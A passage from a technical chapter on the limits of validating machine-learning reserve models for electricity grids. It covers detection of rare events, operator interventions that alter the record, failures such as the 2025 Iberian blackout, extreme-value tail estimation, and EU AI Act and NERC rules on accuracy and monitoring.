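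The operator would need about nine years to detect that the rate has doubled from one event a year to two, if it wants a four-in-five chance of noticing and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. To show with 95% confidence that events happen less than once a decade, it would need 30 years without one. By then it would have replaced most of its power stations and retrained the model many times, so data from the early years would be little evidence about the current version.

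### Operators change the record

A forecast error is supposed to measure what would have happened without intervention, but operators intervene all the time, often because they expect trouble. If they expect a shortage at six and buy imports at four, the record shows no shortage. An analyst who counted only actual emergencies would conclude that the reserve was adequate.

A better test is to count the half-hours in which the error exceeded the recommendation, whatever the operator did. That requires estimating what the error would have been without the intervention. The British project removed trades for this reason. It also excluded wind farms under instruction from the control room, because their output no longer showed what the wind could have produced.

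The control room often instructs wind farms to reduce output when it is very windy and the network is congested. Leaving these periods out of the test means fewer measurements from the conditions in which wind forecast errors are large. A model could look well calibrated on the remaining data and still underestimate the risk on the windiest days.

### Failures outside the error model

A model of forecast errors covers only the risks its designers include in the total. By 2023 the British project had removed sudden power station breakdowns, for which the operator holds a separate reserve. Like Australia's alert levels, the total therefore does not account for the chance that a breakdown and a large forecast error happen on the same evening.

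Reserve can also be in the wrong place. NESO tells participants that it may be unable to use contracted units behind network constraints. The test on past data would count that capacity as available.

Some disturbances are too fast for a half-hourly model to capture. In June 2026, NESO reported that unexpected movements of power were becoming more frequent and pushing the frequency outside its normal range of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz. It bought an extra 200 to 400 MW of its fast-acting Dynamic Containment service while it looked for the cause. NESO has not connected these movements with its reserve model, and the half-hourly errors used to train the model might not show them.

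The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was another kind of failure. The European expert panel's factual report of October 2025 described a cascade of excessive voltage, in which high voltage disconnected generators and their loss pushed the voltage higher still. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which supports the electric and magnetic fields in lines and equipment but does no useful work for customers. A larger reserve against errors in demand or wind forecasts would not in itself have controlled the voltage. A perfectly calibrated reserve model could therefore have passed every test in this chapter and given no warning of the blackout.

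### Partial remedies

In a stress test, engineers examine what the model would recommend in a chosen extreme, such as a repeat of a historic storm with today's wind farms. They can check whether the recommendation rises as it should and whether it would have covered the error. This is particularly important for tree-based models, which may give the same recommendation for a wind speed above any in the record as for the highest recorded speed. A stress test can expose such a weakness, but it does not provide a probability.

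Extreme-value methods estimate probabilities beyond the data by fitting a curve to the largest errors. A common version uses only errors above a threshold $u$ and assumes that

$$P(X>x)=\zeta\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\zeta$ is the share of errors above the threshold, $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail fades. Theory supports this shape for a wide range of distributions if the threshold is high enough.

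The difficulty is estimating $\xi$. Suppose 5% of errors are above 1,500 MW and $\sigma$ is 400 MW. The 99.9% quantile is then 2,590 MW if $\xi$ is −0.2, 3,060 MW if it is close to 0 and 3,870 MW if it is 0.2. With 100 independent events above the threshold, the estimate of $\xi$ is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so all three values are plausible. The method at least shows this uncertainty, which a model that gives only a single quantile does not.

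Simulation can extend the record to years before the present grid existed. An analyst takes several decades of past weather, calculates what today's wind and solar farms would have produced in it, and compares the results with what forecasts would have predicted. The last step is the hardest because it requires old forecasts or a realistic way to recreate them. The simulated years include more storms and cold spells than a four-year record, but any error in the model that generated them will affect them too.

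### Rules on accuracy and monitoring

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply. Such systems must be accurate enough for their purpose throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions, and must monitor performance after the sale. The Act sets no numerical standard for calibration, and it is debatable whether a tool that sizes reserve counts as a safety component. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this type, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

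In North America, the rules apply to the operator's analysis, whatever software produces it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the grid. One of them, TOP-010-1(i), took effect in the United States in April 2018 and requires transmission operators to have procedures for handling poor-quality data and analysis in their real-time assessments. It also requires a separate warning in case their alarm system stops working. An operator could meet these requirements without counting how often its reserve model underestimates the reserve needed.
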